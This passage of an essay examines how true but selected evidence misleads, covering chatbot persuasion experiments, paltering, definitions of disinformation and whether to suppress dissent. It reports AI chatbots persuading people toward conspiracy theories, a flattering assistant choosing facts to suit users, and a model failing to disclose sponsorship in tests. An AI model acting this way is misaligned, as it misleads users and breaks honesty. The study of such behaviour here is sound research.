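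Costello and colleagues corrected the false beliefs straight away, so they did not follow up their participants for long. After a chatbot had argued for a theory, participants read a notice that it might have used false information, then talked to a second chatbot that rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. The second chatbot had the full transcript and the first one's instructions, which few people trying to correct propaganda would have. A rebuttal might also be less effective against paltering, because there would be few false claims to expose.

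Accurate chatbots changed what people were willing to say publicly more than misleading ones did. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share rose by about 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant. However, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations in which a chatbot corrected false beliefs built no lasting skill in telling true claims from false ones.

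Most of these experiments also paid people to have a conversation they might never have chosen. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues noted that a median of 14 minutes of sustained discussion is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Mass persuasion can depend more on how many people a message reaches than on how persuasive it is.

### From one conversation to a scientific community

In the tobacco model, simulated policy makers take selected evidence at face value. The experiments give some support to this assumption, because many real people seem to do something similar, even when the selection is one-sided enough to support a conspiracy theory.

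In the tobacco model, three times as many results of the same strength would triple the surplus of evidence. Real people do not seem to add up evidence this way. In the 2026 experiments, the unrestricted AI made about three times as many claims as the restricted one but moved people less than one and a half times as far. People may treat additional claims as partly repeating earlier ones, or they may stop paying attention. Either would make a propagandist who relies on volume less effective.

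The apparent effect of the accuracy rule fits the model better. In the model, the tobacco propagandist has few spurious results to share when one option is clearly better. Conspiracy theories are mostly false, so a chatbot that must be truthful will have few good arguments for them. It should have more good arguments on a close medical question, where honest studies often conflict. None of these experiments compared clear-cut questions with close ones, so this prediction is untested.

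The experiments also leave out the scientists. Participants in the main studies usually discussed an issue with only one persuader, in one short conversation, while a policy maker in the model hears from a propagandist and several honest scientists over many rounds. The experiments therefore can't show how many honest sources would offset one persuasive chatbot, or what happens when people pass on what they have heard. The corrective conversations are the closest to the model, but in them participants heard a single rebuttal after the propaganda, instead of hearing both sides over the same period.

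The simulated policy makers never forget, so even a weak propagandist can build up a large effect over time. If most of a conversation's effect on real people disappears within months, a propagandist may have to repeat the message just to keep them misled. But each person in the follow-ups had usually discussed an issue only once, and researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

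## What counts as misleading when every statement is true

The cases differ in what the source selects and in which defences work against it.

| Case | Is any of the data false? | What does the source select? | Whom does it mislead? | What motive is enough? | What helps, and what backfires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | In effect, because the model inflates the company's success rates | In practice, patients and outcomes | Doctors | Belief in one drug | Testing each source's results helps, but backfires once the company has convinced the doctor |
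| Heart-rhythm drugs | No | Scientists, by their methods | Scientists, then doctors | A wish for favourable results | Lotteries help; grants for high output backfire |
| Tobacco: forwarding others' studies | No | Results | Officials and the public | A preference for one side | Larger studies usually help; more scientists can backfire |
| Tobacco: running its own studies | No | Which of its studies to publish | Officials and the public | A preference for one side | Registers and more scientists help |
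| Climate contrarians | The measurements are real, but messages to the public add a bias | Short periods of the temperature record | Mostly the public | A preference for one side | Attention in proportion to numbers helps; equal time backfires |
| Balanced journalist | No | One result for each side | The public, by delaying it | None | Weighting by evidence helps; a balance rule backfires |
| Coca-Cola | Not in the research, but at least one campaign claim was false | Topics | Officials and the public | A wish to protect a product | Direct evidence about the product helps; looking for fraud doesn't |
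| Flattering AI assistant, limited to true facts | No | Facts that suit the user | The user | None | Knowing that it flatters helps; banning only invented facts can make flattery harder to detect |
| AI assistant with a sponsor | Some embellishment | Products and caveats | Customers | Instructions from a sponsor | A neutral comparison table helps; sponsor labels barely do |
| Chatbot arguing for conspiracy theories under an accuracy rule | About 6% of claims | Facts | The person it talks to | Instructions to persuade | The accuracy rule weakens the effect but doesn't remove it |

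These sources can mislead without intending to. A sincere sceptic who shared only the studies that found no harm from smoking would misinform the public as badly as a cynical company that did the same.

Adding honest scientists helps the public against a company that runs its own studies, but it can help a company that forwards other people's studies. In the same way, a flattering AI assistant benefits from having more facts to choose from, so a ban on falsehood limits its flattery less. With two facts, the truth-only flatterer could support a user's false opinion 64% of the time. By the same rules, it would find a supporting fact 92% of the time with five facts and 99% of the time with ten, though this calculation is not in the paper.

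### Lying, misleading and paltering

In a January 1998 interview, Jim Lehrer asked President Bill Clinton whether he had had a sexual relationship with Monica Lewinsky. Clinton replied, "There is not a sexual relationship". The relationship had ended months earlier, so his answer was literally true, but many viewers concluded that there had never been one.

Philosophers distinguish lying, which requires saying something you believe to be false, from misleading, which can be done with true statements that lead the audience to infer something false. Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading is usually no better morally than lying. If she is right, a company that deliberately misleads the public can't excuse itself on the grounds that every study it quoted was accurate.

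*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studies paltering, or misleading people with true statements, in negotiations. It distinguishes paltering from a lie of omission, which is passively failing to disclose a relevant fact. A drug company that says nothing about its failed trials lies by omission, and it palters if it also advertises the successful ones as though they were typical.

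In their main experiment, 80 students each tried to sell a piece of land, face to face, to a buyer who was secretly working with the researchers. The land was worth $36 million to $44 million for housing, but more than $60 million for commercial development. The sellers knew that the buyer's firm built housing. The buyer always planned to develop the land commercially, and when the sellers asked about this, some buyers admitted it and some lied. Others paltered, with answers such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

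| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| A palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| A lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The palter misled sellers almost as effectively as the lie. The differences were not statistically significant, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest advantage for lying. Before the sellers learned the truth, they trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally. Afterwards, their trust fell by 1.9 points on a seven-point scale if the buyer had paltered and by 2.2 points if the buyer had lied.

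People also seem more willing to palter than to lie. In an online experiment about selling a used car, 71% of participants chose a palter over the truth, while 55% of a separate group chose a lie over the truth. A smaller share chose the lie even though it gave a better chance of a sale (80%, compared with 60% for the palter).

One of the researchers, Francesca Gino, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. On the website that published Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors say that she helped collect data only for a survey of executives, and the fourth says he doesn't know. So as far as the co-authors can tell, she did not collect the data for either of these experiments.

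Paltering works because the listener adds a false assumption. The sellers assumed that the buyer's remark answered their question, much as readers of a tobacco pamphlet might assume that the studies in it are typical. A suspicious seller could have asked the buyer again about this particular piece of land, but a reader can't question a pamphlet.

### Must misinformation be false?

Some definitions of disinformation exclude the selective use of true evidence because they require a false statement. In 1996, the philosopher Luciano Floridi used a broader definition. He wrote that disinformation arises whenever "the process of information is defective", and his examples included leaving out relevant facts. By 2005, he required the content to be false and its source to know it was false. In 2004, James Fetzer treated disinformation as closely parallel to lying.

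Fallis (2015), in *What Is Disinformation?*, argues that these definitions misclassify some cases. Floridi's 2005 version is too broad because it counts satire and road maps as disinformation. The editors of *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, know that their stories are false, and mapmakers know that they draw roads too wide. Fetzer's definition avoids this problem by requiring an intention to mislead, but it still excludes true statements that mislead.

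Fallis instead defines disinformation as misleading information that has the function of misleading. Information is misleading if it is likely to create false beliefs, even if nobody believes it on a particular occasion. Its function is the role that explains why it exists. Somebody may have designed it to mislead, or it may have spread because it misleads people, just as an insect's camouflage evolved without a designer.

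In *Fake News!*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2023) illustrate misleading truths with the statement that *The Lancet*, a respected medical journal, published an article linking vaccines to autism. The statement is true, but the journal retracted the article in 2010, and hundreds of later studies failed to replicate the finding. Some researchers call such a statement "malinformation" if the person making it intends to mislead. Weatherall and O'Connor doubt that such sharp distinctions are useful, and use "misinformation" for all misleading content, meaning content that tends to make at least some people's beliefs less accurate.

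In *Knowledge and Disinformation*, Simion (2023) proposes defining disinformation as content disposed to generate ignorance. This definition is broader in another way, because it would cover a campaign that leaves people uncertain without convincing them of anything false.

A serious problem with the broader definitions is that every report leaves something out and almost any true statement will mislead somebody. Weatherall and O'Connor note that even rational people can move further apart after seeing the same evidence if they start with different background beliefs. Each may then think the evidence has misled the other, and calling it misinformation may reflect little more than the speaker's own beliefs. *Misinformation Mistakes*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, accuses much of the philosophical literature on misinformation of trying to justify judging claims by the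 political tribe of the people who make them.

The accusation doesn't fit the propaganda models well, since they explain how selection misleads people whatever the politics of the source. But the person who builds a simulation knows that B is better, and can therefore tell which audience holds a false belief. In a real dispute, people often disagree about which belief is false.

### Which selections mislead?

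A useful standard has to separate misleading selections of evidence from ordinary ones. The balanced journalist and Coca-Cola are good test cases because the journalist means no harm and the research Coca-Cola promoted was often sound.

Intent is the most familiar standard, and many laws depend on it. By this standard, the journalist is not misleading anyone. Coca-Cola's campaign probably is, since the company's plan described the science of energy balance as a "weapon", but an executive who sincerely believed that exercise was the answer to obesity would not be. The same study of exercise would also count as misleading when the company's press office shared it but not when a keen runner did, although readers would learn the same thing from both. Intent therefore helps in deciding whom to blame, but it is a poor guide to what will mislead people.

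Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who studies signalling in animals and bacteria, judges a signal by whether it benefits its sender at the receiver's expense, not by the sender's intent. By this test, Coca-Cola is misleading too, but the journalist probably isn't, because he or she gains little from the public's confusion. According to MediaWell's *Defining Disinformation*, Fallis objects that false compliments can benefit the recipient.

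Another standard compares the selection with the whole body of evidence. Take the journalist who covers 20 scientists, with p_B = 0.55 and ten trials per study. One average round of balanced news moves a reader's credence in B from 0.25 to 0.27, while all 20 results would move it to 0.95. But two results picked at random would move it only to 0.33, and nobody would call a short, random sample misleading. The fair comparison is therefore with a random sample of the same length. The journalist still fails, but by less. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper.)

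Whether the studies Coca-Cola promoted were misleading depends on the question being asked. They may have been a fair sample of research on exercise, but not of research on the causes of obesity. An official deciding whether to tax soft drinks needs the wider sample. O'Connor and Freeborn don't adopt a formal definition of "misleading", but they say any definition should cover cases like this one. They are using the case to test definitions, which won't persuade someone who doubts that accurate research on exercise can mislead.

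The last standard is whether the source could have foreseen that its audience would end up with less accurate beliefs. Coca-Cola could easily have foreseen this. The journalist perhaps could not at first, but an editor who knows the experiments on false balance can, so the same practice may start as an honest mistake and later become negligent. But research on exercise from a public health agency would also lower people's credence that soft drinks cause obesity. The agency avoids misleading them by publishing the evidence on soft drinks too, so it makes more sense to judge everything a source tells its audience about a question than to judge each item separately.

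The most workable standard combines the last two. A selection is misleading if its source could foresee that it would leave the audience further from the truth on the question they care about than a fair sample of the same length would. Someone must still judge what is true or what a fair sample would contain, so this standard doesn't remove Weatherall and O'Connor's worry. But people can often detect a skewed selection without knowing which side is right.

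### Checking claims one at a time

A fact-checker who judged statements one at a time would pass all five of the studies that the company mailed out in the earlier example. But the chance that five studies drawn at random from those 20 would all favour A is only 1 in 15,504. A fact-checker could work this out from a list of the 20 studies and their results, without deciding whether A or B was better.

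Simion similarly concludes that tracking disinformation must go "well beyond mere fact checking". Coca-Cola's campaign would be harder to check than the five studies, because there is no agreed list of topics that a fair account of obesity should cover.

A rule that an AI system may state only truths has the same weakness as fact-checking. Under such a rule, a chatbot still moved people towards conspiracy theories, though less than without the rule. Some developers' guidelines go further. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, prohibits creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. Since early 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, has counted it as a lie of omission to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding.

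These rules come close to the standard of foreseeable false belief, and they allow an assistant to leave out facts that don't matter. But models don't always follow them. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 after adopting its rule, and the model still usually failed to disclose the sponsorship in the flight-booking tests.

Misleading selection is harder to test for than falsehood, but some tests work without settling the underlying dispute. A developer could ask the same question on behalf of two users with opposite opinions and compare the facts each receives. If the facts change with the user's opinion, at least one user is getting a slanted selection. This test would catch flattery, but not a bias that affects every user alike, such as a preference for a sponsor.

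### Whether to suppress industry-backed dissent

Some philosophers and scientists want to keep misleading dissent out of journals or the news as well as expose it. In 2003, the *South African Medical Journal* announced that it would no longer publish certain dissenting views on AIDS, including denials that HIV causes it. The South African government had used such views to justify limiting antiretroviral drugs, and the journal argued that printing and refuting these views took resources away from fighting the epidemic.

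Journals that want to suppress only harmful dissent need a way to recognise it. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed one in a 2015 article on climate scepticism. They count dissent as harmful when, among other conditions, the research violates established scientific standards and protects producers from risk while putting the public at greater risk.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reject this and similar tests as unreliable. In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014), they argue that targeting dissent as an obstacle to public policy is "both misguided and dangerous". Experiments cited in Coates's *Does it Harm Science to Suppress Dissenting Evidence?* (2024) support their concern, because reviewers were more likely to reject papers that contradicted their own views. Reviewers allowed to suppress bad dissent might therefore suppress good dissent too.

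Coates's simulations mostly favour openness, even with one biased agent. But with open publication, that agent kept the scientists from ever settling permanently on the better option. Hiding dissent produced a lasting consensus, which was sometimes wrong. When there was no biased agent, hiding dissent also helped the scientists agree on the better option sooner, which could matter in an epidemic. With ten honest scientists, hiding dissent did better overall only when there were at least three biased agents, and both policies then did very badly. Coates warns that this last result may be an artefact of the model.

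O'Connor and Freeborn take a middle position. They accept that much of the research Coca-Cola funded is hard to classify as either propaganda or normal science, but believe that people can identify and deal with inappropriate dissent in many other cases.

Biddle and Leuschner's test would apply to a company's badly designed trials of its own drug, but not to the sound studies that the tobacco industry forwarded or to good research on exercise, because that work meets scientific standards. Refusing to publish such studies would skew the literature in the opposite direction. Trial registers and rules that require companies to give context suit these cases better, because they leave the studies in print and make it harder to hide the rest of the evidence.
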